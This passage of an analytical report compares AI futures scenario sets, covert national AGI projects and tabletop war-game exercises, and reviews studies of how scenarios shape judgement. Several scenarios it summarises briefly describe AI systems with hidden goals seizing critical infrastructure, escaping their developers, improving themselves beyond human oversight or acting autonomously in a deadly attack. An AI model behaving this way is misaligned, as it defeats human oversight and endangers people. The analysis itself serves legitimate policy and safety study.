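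For the earlier set, the office chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Staff compared each outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 the office made job losses a separate, sixth factor and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. Four of the five new scenarios are rewrites of old ones, so most of the selection still dates from 2023.

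The office sorts the scenarios by how fast AI improves. On the first trajectory, progress slows. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. On the second, progress continues, and AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. On the third, AI automates its own development and from 2029 outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task.

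| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progresses slowly, AI shares crash in 2028, and the technology adds little to economic growth. Progress is also slow in Open Frontier, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth, people keep control of most decisions, wages rise, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. In Take-Off, the United States and China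 are in an arms race, and the leading American system has hidden goals of its own and controls critical infrastructure.

The scores are rough. For example, Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation in the text but about 4 in the chart. A more serious problem is that some combinations of factors are missing. Take-Off, the only scenario with superhuman AI, also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Officials can therefore test a policy against superhuman AI in an arms race, but not under an agreement, which is the future that *AI 2040* recommends. If a policy fails in Take-Off, they can't tell whether the AI's capability or the rivalry caused the failure. Comparing scenarios on the same trajectory doesn't help much either, because they differ on all five of the other factors.

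Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the new set. The office thanks 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, for reviewing the work or giving advice.

Some of the office's seven key findings follow from how it built the set. For instance, it finds that AI will keep improving, but it had defined even the lowest capability score as systems substantially better than today's. It also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which is a forecast, although the office says likelihoods are outside its scope. In the Open Frontier scenario, those companies don't dominate. The finding that AI could do serious harm even without dramatic progress is more informative. Rogue systems still cause outages in Open Frontier after progress slows, so a department can't delay its safety policy just because it expects a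 slowdown.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* combines the two forms, with five parallel scenarios that each split into two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies come to control the market. In Diplomacy, an AI system escapes from its developer and frightens governments into cooperating. Arms race is about the United States and China, and in Take-off, AI improves itself beyond human oversight. Some branch points are very specific. Plateau splits on whether one company's huge final training run succeeds, and Arms race splits on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it.

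The Centre for Future Generations chose the nine yes-or-no questions behind the set from a list of 25. It kept questions that did not depend too much on one another and whose answers would change large decisions. It dropped job losses because they largely follow from what AI can do, and a Taiwan crisis because it mostly matters through its effects on other factors.

To reduce the 512 combinations, the staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. One doubtful rule was that an arms race is unrealistic unless AI can already speed up AI research at least threefold. The staff thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a national security priority. But governments act on what they expect, as the United States did over the imagined missile gap. The rule therefore excludes a future in which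 two governments race, perhaps secretly, towards something that neither is close to building.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government reviewed the drafts. Unlike the British office, the centre excluded people who worked in industry, to keep out commercial interests. The first draft of Arms race assumed that competition between states would lead to open conflict. After reviewers argued that governments might be more careful, the centre added an ending with a long standoff.

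The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Arms race closely resembles that story. Both include a Chinese research zone beside a power station and a carefully timed theft of American model weights. Because of this overlap in people, the resemblance is weak evidence that events would go this way. The British and European sets aren't fully independent either, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the foresight researcher Hamish Hobbs advised on both.

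Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) want their scenarios to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the odds. For example, better protection for model weights would matter enormously in Arms race, where a theft lets China catch up. It would do nothing in one ending of Plateau, where a company publishes the weights itself and hackers remove the safeguards. Better defence against cyberattacks would help in both scenarios, and in Take-off as well, so a government that could afford only one policy would have a reason to choose cyber defence. But a policy that helps in four scenarios out of five doesn't have an 80% chance of helping, because the writers chose the scenarios for variety and not in proportion to how likely they are.

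### Secret projects in the two sets

The British set has no secret national project. The closest cases are Augmented Growth, where some countries are suspected of evading the safety standards, and Take-Off, where China's nationalisation of its AI industry is publicly known. The reader of each scenario also knows how capable the best AI is. None of the six scores describes the difference between what a rival has and what the British government thinks it has, which is the central problem with a covert project.

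A department could therefore find that its policy works in all five scenarios and still be unprepared for a hidden rival. It might also take the omission as a judgement that a secret project is unlikely, which the Government Office for Science never made. The office suggests adding shocks to the scenarios, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. A covert project would make a good shock. In Slow Burn, the public slowdown could be hiding rapid progress in one country. In Augmented Growth, the suspicions about evasion could prove correct. In Take-Off, China could prove to be ahead when Washington thought it was behind. Adding a shock would take much less work than writing a sixth scenario, and would also let the department test whether the same response works in a calm world and in an arms race.

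The European set deals directly with secret projects. In its Arms race scenario, the United States starts the first one in 2026, when the president brings the three leading AI companies together to work in government data centres with no outside connections. Only 200 people know about it, and the companies tell the rest of their staff vague lies. China soon finds out and responds with its own consortium near the Three Gorges Dam. Satellite pictures reveal the construction, and people notice that well-known Chinese researchers have gone silent on social media. European intelligence also uncovers the American project. By mid-2027 both projects are public knowledge.

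Secrecy therefore lasts about a year at most, much less than in most past weapons programmes. Projects this large might well be discovered sooner. But the plot is mainly about how governments behave after they discover a secret project, which is an easier problem than deciding what to do when they have found nothing.

Two of the other storylines come closer to that problem. In Diplomacy, the American president considers a treaty with China but worries that either country could run a secret site. The two leaders instead agree to stop companies from releasing models above a certain capability, without restricting research inside the laboratories. Anyone can see a public release, so the agreement doesn't depend on inspectors finding secret sites. It keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but both governments know it does nothing about a covert project.

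In the standoff that ends Arms race, the two countries agree to pause some military AI. Each knows where the other's main data centres are and suspects that there are more. Outside auditors watch the known sites and chip factories, but satellites can't find small underground data centres. Each side repeatedly accuses the other of cheating, and cyberattacks follow, but neither will start a war over intelligence it can't confirm. The scenario shows believably how suspicion could damage an agreement without destroying it. It also suggests that officials should decide beforehand how much evidence they would need to act.

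### OpenAI's four futures

OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team looked two years ahead in *AI Global Scenario-Planning* and used two drivers, compute capacity and how widely people and businesses adopt AI, according to an annotated repost of the document. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* describes the result as a grid of four futures, with American compute relative to China's on one axis and American adoption on the other. In "America's AI Century", the best future for the United States, the country removes the obstacles to building data centres and leads on both axes. China could win in two of the four futures.

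Grids like this are easy to remember, but the choice of axes largely determines the advice. With these two axes, America escapes a bad future by building more data centres, which OpenAI needs, or by using more AI, which OpenAI sells. In a document on American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) had already warned of an "Electron Gap", because China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. The figure matters because AI needs a great deal of electricity, but OpenAI would benefit directly if the government acted on it.

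A covert project would make little difference on this grid. Suppose China has 20 million H100e, the United States has 11 times as much, and China hides another 500,000. The true ratio of US to Chinese compute would then be about 10.7 instead of 11, a change that would matter only if an agreement restricted everyone else.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures in which AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies has arrived by 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, adopted AI faster, and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on answers collected from American ones). Democracies are well ahead and set the rules. In the second, the United States has not acted, and Chinese companies have caught up or taken the lead with the help of American chips.

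The argument for the first future depends on compute. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help with the next round of research. A lead in chips should therefore grow into a lead in AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American models were at least several months ahead when the paper came out in May 2026, and Anthropic thinks prompt action could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months.

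Some critics expect shortages to push Chinese companies into finding better algorithms. The paper responds that finding them also takes compute, and adds that Chinese executives name the chip shortage as their main constraint. This is reasonable evidence that the controls slow China down, but weaker evidence that tighter controls would produce a lead of a particular length.

The two scenarios can't settle that question, because they cover only two of the four combinations of Washington tightening the controls or not and China falling behind or keeping up. The paper describes the one where the recommended policy works and the one where neglecting it ends badly. It leaves out the futures in which China keeps up despite tight controls or falls behind despite loose ones. The same two scenarios could be written whether tighter controls raised the chance of a large American lead from 50% to 60%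 or from 20% to 80%, although the policy would be worth much less in the first case.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring evidence against them. This is partly unfair, since Anthropic's paper answers some objections. But the paper includes no scenario in which its own policy fails, though one would have been easy to add. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the paper's timing "no coincidence".

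The company has a commercial interest here too, because it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from limits on their chips and on copying. It also argues that a lead would protect democracies from automated repression and give companies more time for safety testing. Those arguments may be right despite the commercial interest, but a government should check the figures with someone who doesn't sell AI.

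Both companies treat compute as decisive, but OpenAI's best future has America building more of it, while Anthropic puts more weight on China getting less. Tighter controls would give Chinese buyers more reason to conceal their purchases, which would make a hidden stock of chips harder to count. The paper doesn't explore this consequence. In its second scenario, China catches up through known companies, and neither scenario includes a secret state project.

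The paper also reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models to themselves instead of publishing the weights. They have ordinary business reasons to do this, but if it continues, foreign analysts will be less able to judge China's capabilities from its published models.

### From a scenario to a contingency plan

A scenario helps a government prepare only once someone decides who will do what. A contingency plan needs a trigger (an observable event that puts the plan into effect), an owner responsible for responding, and an action the owner has prepared beforehand.

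The Government Office for Science says a department can begin by asking how it would meet its objectives in each scenario, what it could measure to find out which one was coming true, and where its current plan would fail. To adapt the scenarios, the health department kept only the three with more capable AI, took high capability as given, and concentrated on what was uncertain for hospitals and care homes, such as whether Britain would build its own systems or buy them. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to find out whether the results were credible. A defence ministry could similarly take a covert project as given and vary its size and how soon anyone found it.

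A government that set up one central AGI project would have to plan for a Chinese AGI breakthrough, because it would have committed its national effort to staying ahead. The triggers and responses below are invented examples of what such a plan might contain.

| Trigger | Owner | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers leave several Chinese companies at once and no new employer appears | Intelligence agency | Study the group and report within 30 days |
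| A large batch of chips leaves a factory and reaches no known user | Trade ministry, with the intelligence agency | Trace the shipment, tighten security around model weights and ask Beijing for an explanation |
| Two independent sources confirm a model well ahead of any known one | Head of government | Warn allies, protect critical networks and open talks on a joint pause |

The responses become more drastic as the evidence gets stronger. This matters because weak signs produce many false alarms. The Americans could tolerate the many false alerts before the first Soviet atomic test because each one led only to more flights and laboratory work. If they had mobilised the army each time, officials would soon have switched the system off or started a war.

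Each trigger also needs a clear threshold. A vague one such as "signs of unusual activity" would leave officials arguing about whether it had been met, especially in a crisis. The plan should include criteria for standing down as well. Otherwise, emergency measures could outlast the suspicion that led to them, and China might treat them as a threat.

A scenario can expose a step that planners forgot. In Arms race, American officials discover the theft of their model weights and keep it quiet. A month later they cut China off from European chip-making equipment without warning the European Union. Angered by this, the European Commission's president confirms the existence of the secret American project in a speech. Anyone turning this story into a plan would add a call to Brussels before the sanctions. The call takes almost no effort, but it is easy to forget when the plan considers only China.

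### When monitoring pays

A simple stress test shows what a scenario contributes to a decision and what it can't. Suppose a scenario suggests that an unnoticed covert project would cost a country 100 units. Monitoring chip sales and power use would cost 2 units, and would cut the loss to 40 because the government would have time to respond. All of these numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that a covert project exists, the expected cost is 100*p* without monitoring and 2 + 40*p* with it. Monitoring pays when

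$$p > \frac{2}{100-40} \approx 3.3\%$$

Now add a crash programme that costs 20 units and cuts the loss to 20. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance of a covert project | Do nothing | Monitor | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.4 | 20.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| 50% | 50 | 22 | 30 |

The crash programme is better than doing nothing once the chance of a covert project passes 25%, but it is better than monitoring only above 90%. A scenario that lets the government only race or do nothing would therefore make racing look far better than it is. Writing out the story in detail can reveal the cheaper option of monitoring, and this is probably the most useful thing a scenario does for such a decision.

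The result depends on how well monitoring works. Suppose that finding the project cuts the loss to 20 and missing it leaves the loss at 100. An average loss of 40 then means that monitoring finds a real project 75% of the time. At the historical rate of about 11% a year, reaching 75% would take about 12 years. If the government has only five years, the chance of finding the project is about 44%, and monitoring is worthwhile only when *p* is above 5.7%, even if the price stays at 2 units. False alarms also raise the threshold. In the original example, if monitoring leads to unnecessary responses that add an average loss of 1 unit when there is no project, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 4.9%.

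Planners can also use the threshold to choose triggers. With the original numbers, a government that puts the chance of a covert project at 2% has no reason to pay for monitoring. If it then sees a sign that is three times as likely when a project exists as when it doesn't, its estimate rises to about 5.8%, and monitoring becomes worthwhile. That sign is a sensible trigger for monitoring, but the chance is still far too low to justify the crash programme.

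Neither the British nor the European set can supply *p*. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Counting scenarios wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. Two of the centre's ten endings follow from secret state projects and none of the five British scenarios has one, so the count would give a probability of 20% from one set and zero from the other. The estimate has to come from people who study chip sales, intelligence and past programmes and are willing to have their forecasts scored. For this decision, they only need to say whether the chance is well above or well below 3%.

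## Exercises in which people play the governments

A contingency plan works only if officials recognise its trigger and can agree on what to do next. Tabletop exercises test this by leaving the decisions to live players. Players on the American team don't know whether a secret Chinese project exists or how far it has got, whereas someone writing a story about one has to imagine that ignorance. Players also do things the designers didn't anticipate, and may have only minutes to respond to a threat that a writer could think about for a week.

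Two groups of researchers have described their exercises in enough detail to assess them. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams can run secret projects against one another. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players advise the American president on a crisis the designers have scripted.

### A secret project in Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Outside conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which played the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams tried to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change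 society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its AI research among the projects available at its current level of technology. No team knows what the others have chosen. A facilitator then resolves all the choices at once and tells the players what has happened in the world.

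A team starts a secret programme by telling the facilitator that its research is secret, and the facilitator works out the results privately. For example, Tencent's players might start a secret project to build transformative AI. If the American players suspect something next turn, they can use one of their actions on a cyber operation against Tencent, with Microsoft's help. The facilitator considers each side's cyber power, rolls a die and decides whether the operation succeeds. If it does, the Americans can steal or sabotage the research.

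When teams make a treaty, the facilitator can also ask each party privately whether it will comply or cheat, and tells it how easy cheating would be, given how much effort the teams have put into verification. In the final turn, a team that deploys transformative AI rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point together, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

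A secret project is much easier to run in this game than in the covert branch of *AI 2040*. Researchers, data and chips all count towards a single research score, so a team does not have to divert chips or hide a power supply. The games can show how often players want a secret project, but they are almost no help in judging how long a state could hide one.

### What players did in 43 games

Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. It often happened in secret, and players who thought they were winning found out near the end that a rival had their work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by how often one side led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. In that position, a successful theft on the last turn can reverse the race before anyone can respond. They also noticed that building up cyber power seemed to cause more instability than building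 up armies, perhaps because teams could do it privately.

Players on most teams acted honestly in public and did the opposite in private. The American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than the Chinese companies did from theirs. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leading side from finishing.

Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources broke them. This is weaker evidence against a treaty like Plan A than it seems, because someone will often break an agreement even if each party is likely to keep it. If each of four parties keeps its word 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%.

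A team that cheats on the last turn has little to lose, because the game ends before it can face the retaliation a real government would. Players also tended to draft their agreements in a hurry when a race was nearly over. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from building trust over years and signing treaties with strict verification, which is closer to what Plan A proposes. Most of the failed agreements they describe probably did not test that approach.

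Another result is more striking. In almost every game the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. If all of *n* independent games go the same way, the lowest underlying rate that would produce such a streak at least one time in twenty is

$$r = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 games this is 93%, so the streak is very unlikely to be luck. But it describes players on their last turn, who win by deploying and would miss the ending if they waited. Some teams paused earlier, and those games tended to end better.

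The games also weren't independent. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they compared notes along the way. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the others. The paper mostly uses "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The players were not typical officials, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations except the shortage of counts.

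Some of their findings come directly from the rules. They report that nationalising AI companies is easier for China and often gives it an advantage. When the American team tried it, the facilitator made them pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or the courts. That check may well be realistic, but it means the finding partly reflects the designers' own judgement.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the exercise than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. To their chagrin, the faster pace proved closer to what happened. This supports the rules' treatment of technology, but not their treatment of how governments behave.

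*Beyond human control*, an account of a session in Paris, shows how a game's rules can shape the outcome. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody spent anything on safety, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model killed everyone. Gruetzemacher hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. That's a reasonable aim for teaching, but the ending mostly reflects the designers' assumptions, so it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

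### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. In each session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the principals committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response, then learn how events have developed and recommend another. Rich Girven, who works on the project, wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

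Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a covert project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for help.

Players had to decide whether the technical claims were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They gave opposite advice on the same intelligence report, depending largely on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even if this meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding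 with China. The disagreement was about what AGI would do for whoever had it, so better spying on China wouldn't have settled it.

The one difference in Girven's summary is that China announces its programme. Officials then know that Beijing wants them to believe in the programme, and have to judge whether it is bluffing. With a covert project, they would instead rely on secret reports, which could be wrong because the source lied or the analysts misread the evidence, as happened with Iraq in 2002.

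RAND could learn more by varying the quality of the evidence. Half the groups could get a report from a single defector, and the other half could also get records of missing chips and the names of researchers who had disappeared. If both halves asked for a crash programme equally often, the extra evidence would have little effect on the decision, and an American government might start a race based on a single unconfirmed report.

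Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, does leave players in doubt about who is responsible for a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the series, describes four runs that began in spring 2025. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI out of human control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

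These responses are incompatible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. A government that had spent the week preparing to fight China would have antagonised the country it now needed most. The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is close to what the players asked for, if it can be made to work.

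With only four runs, the formula above gives a lowest plausible rate of 47% even when all the groups agree. The table shows how many players of each kind took part.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

About a third of the players had worked in government, and most of those were in a single run. Smith and colleagues say they would need many more runs of a scenario to judge which policies work best. They plan to repeat this scenario and give players something the earlier groups lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. The comparison would be useful as long as they change only one thing at a time.

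RAND has continued the series in 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In Europe, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in three sessions about criminals who misuse a government-backed AI model. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the second turn introduced an equally capable rival model that anyone could download, so the government lost the leverage it had over the first model. A hidden foreign project could similarly weaken a policy that relies on controlling known companies.

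### The exercises behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, but they can't serve as an independent check on the story. Its authors decided which of the players' ideas were plausible enough to use, so a resemblance between the exercises and the story could come from the players or from that selection.

To treat the games as evidence, a reader would need to know where each one started, who decided whether an action succeeded, and how all 25 ended, including any that differed greatly from the published plot. A game in which China's players never tried to steal a model would be as informative as one in which they did. The fairest test would be to have people who haven't read *AI 2027* play from its opening situation, with a facilitator who doesn't share its authors' views.

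### Who plays Beijing

In these exercises, people outside China mostly decide how China behaves. None of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place in China. Twenty-one were held in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that, despite this confidence, the players may not have portrayed the Western characters any more accurately. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

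In the games, the people playing China tended to put safety first and behaved more predictably than those playing the United States, and the facilitators gradually became more accepting of the idea that China might win. But most of the players cared about AI safety themselves, and such a player may portray Xi Jinping as cautious whether or not he is. American generals might portray him as aggressive, and it would be just as hard to learn anything about Beijing from that.

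The teams playing the Chinese government and its national champion usually sat at one table and planned together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. Real governments have been less united, as when the Soviet military misled the Politburo about its biological weapons. Two or three friends playing "China" will rarely invent that kind of internal deception. A designer could make room for it by dividing China into a leader, a security service and a company, each with its own secrets.

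RAND has nobody play China, which avoids the problem of players portraying it badly, but this means China can only do what is in the script. Players in Two Moonshots could recommend an understanding with Beijing, but nobody could respond for China by refusing it, or by accepting it and cheating.

American officials have also played both sides. *Beyond human control* reports, citing Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that the White House started planning for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room, tried to anticipate what each country would do and played the two against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't disclose how the exercises ended. The officials presumably had intelligence on China that other players lack, which should have helped, but any mistakes the agencies were making would have carried over into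 the exercises.

A newer approach is to have an AI play one of the governments. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move supplies for the American military. When the Americans defended a wide range of targets, it attacked undefended logistics software and corrupted the data that planners used to make decisions. An agent like this isn't subject to social pressure from the other players, and it can play the same opening hundreds of times. But it can draw only on what its designers trained it on. Published doctrine may be a fair guide to how China would fight, but it wouldn't include plans for breaking a secret agreement.

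The obvious improvement is to invite Chinese players, such as retired officials or scholars who advise the government. They would have reasons to guard what they revealed, and might portray China as Beijing wants foreigners to see it. Their choices would still be worth comparing with those of Americans in the same role. If the two groups behaved alike, the players' nationality would matter less than critics fear. American planners could use any differences to decide which of their beliefs about China to check first.

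### Do role-players predict real decisions?

There is some evidence that role-play predicts decisions better than thinking about them does. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He took six real conflicts with known outcomes, including a dispute over nurses' pay and an occupation of a museum by Dutch artists. Some people read a description and predicted the decision using their own judgement. Game theorists did the same, using game theory where it helped. Others, mostly students, played the people involved and negotiated with one another, and Green used their decision as the forecast.

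| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |

In a later study, Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in the position of each party to a conflict, without acting it out. Their forecasts were right about a third of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing, and naval postgraduate students did no better than undergraduates. When groups acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their forecasts were correct. This matters for intelligence work, where an analyst usually works alone and tries to think like the Chinese government. The improvement seems to come from the interaction, probably because one person can't keep track of how each side's move changes what the other wants.

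The studies covered only six conflicts, so a single one can move the average by up to 17 percentage points. Each role-play forecast took about six people, while a game theorist worked alone. That probably doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, because pooling six guesses that are no better than chance wouldn't produce 64% accuracy. Green also knew how the conflicts had ended when he prepared the materials, and might have made the decisive pressures more prominent than they were at the time. But all the groups used these materials, so his hindsight could explain the gap only if it helped the role-players more than the others.

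A bigger worry is that the result may not carry over to AI. Green's participants chose from a short list of decisions, and the person who wrote it knew that it included the right answer. Nobody can write such a list for a rivalry over AGI. A New Zealand student also has a better idea of what a nurse wants from a pay dispute than of what a Politburo member would want from a treaty on superintelligence. Running more games wouldn't fix this, since every group would start from the same mistaken description of the situation.

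Green's results also apply only to decisions. They support using a game to predict whether leaders would sign an agreement, cheat on it or retaliate, but not whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator and a die roll determine that outcome. A designer who wanted realistic odds of detection would have to take them from past programmes or from trials with real inspectors.

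Exercise designers could test how well the people who play China predict Beijing's near-term decisions. For example, a month before Beijing restricted imports of the H20 chip, designers could have asked players to decide whether China would buy it. Many American players would probably have chosen to buy every chip on offer, since the usual argument for export controls is that China badly wants the chips. Scoring a few dozen such decisions against what Beijing did would show how much to trust the same players when they decide whether China cheats on a treaty.

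## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Green's role-players predicted decisions better than people who only thought about the decisions. But most officials will read a scenario instead of acting it out, and the experiments on readers are less encouraging. Readers often find a story more likely when a well-chosen detail is added, even though every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

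### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

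Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People probably commit it in part because they judge how well the parts of a story fit together. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a diplomatic break, so the two events seemed natural together, although the invasion itself was unlikely. The same forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

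Different people answered each version in this experiment, so no individual contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded its readers of a real danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the story produced the better estimate. Neither event happened in 1983, but both estimates were below 1%, so the outcome doesn't show which was closer. The experiment does show that the answer depends on how much of a story the question includes. This matters in government because the agency that wants money to meet a threat usually also writes the story about it.

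Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a meek businessman with an old conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. Half of them were given the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. The other half were given the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this as more likely than drug addiction.

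"China hides chips as insurance against the collapse of the agreement" has the same form. The motive is believable and not obvious, so it could make cheating seem more likely than the bare statement "China hides chips" does, even though that statement covers every motive. Officials can guard against this by writing down a probability for the bare statement before they read the story. If their estimate then rises, they should be able to point to a fact they hadn't known, such as how many chips smugglers have already brought into China, and not just to a memorable scene.

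Changing the wording of the question also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Some psychologists think this shows that people often misread questions about probability rather than reason badly. Either way, an agency could easily apply the fix by asking its analysts in how many of 100 such agreements China would hide a project, and in how many of those 100 it would hide one as insurance.

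### Easy and hard to picture

Imagining an event can by itself make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Later researchers found that the effect can reverse. People who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

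A secret data centre inside a mountain, with guards and buried power cables, is much easier to imagine than a hundred ordinary data centres that each under-report their chips by 1%, though the latter might be the more likely way to cheat. Officials who read only the mountain scenario may therefore look for the wrong thing. They need equally detailed alternative branches, including one with a dull form of cheating and one in which China complies.

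Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, add that once people have envisioned a scenario, they are quicker to see evidence that it is coming true. After the mountain story, any tunnel in western China may look suspicious. Analysts can guard against this by deciding in advance what they would expect to see in each branch, and by looking for evidence against the project's existence as well as for it.

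### Experts who took every story seriously

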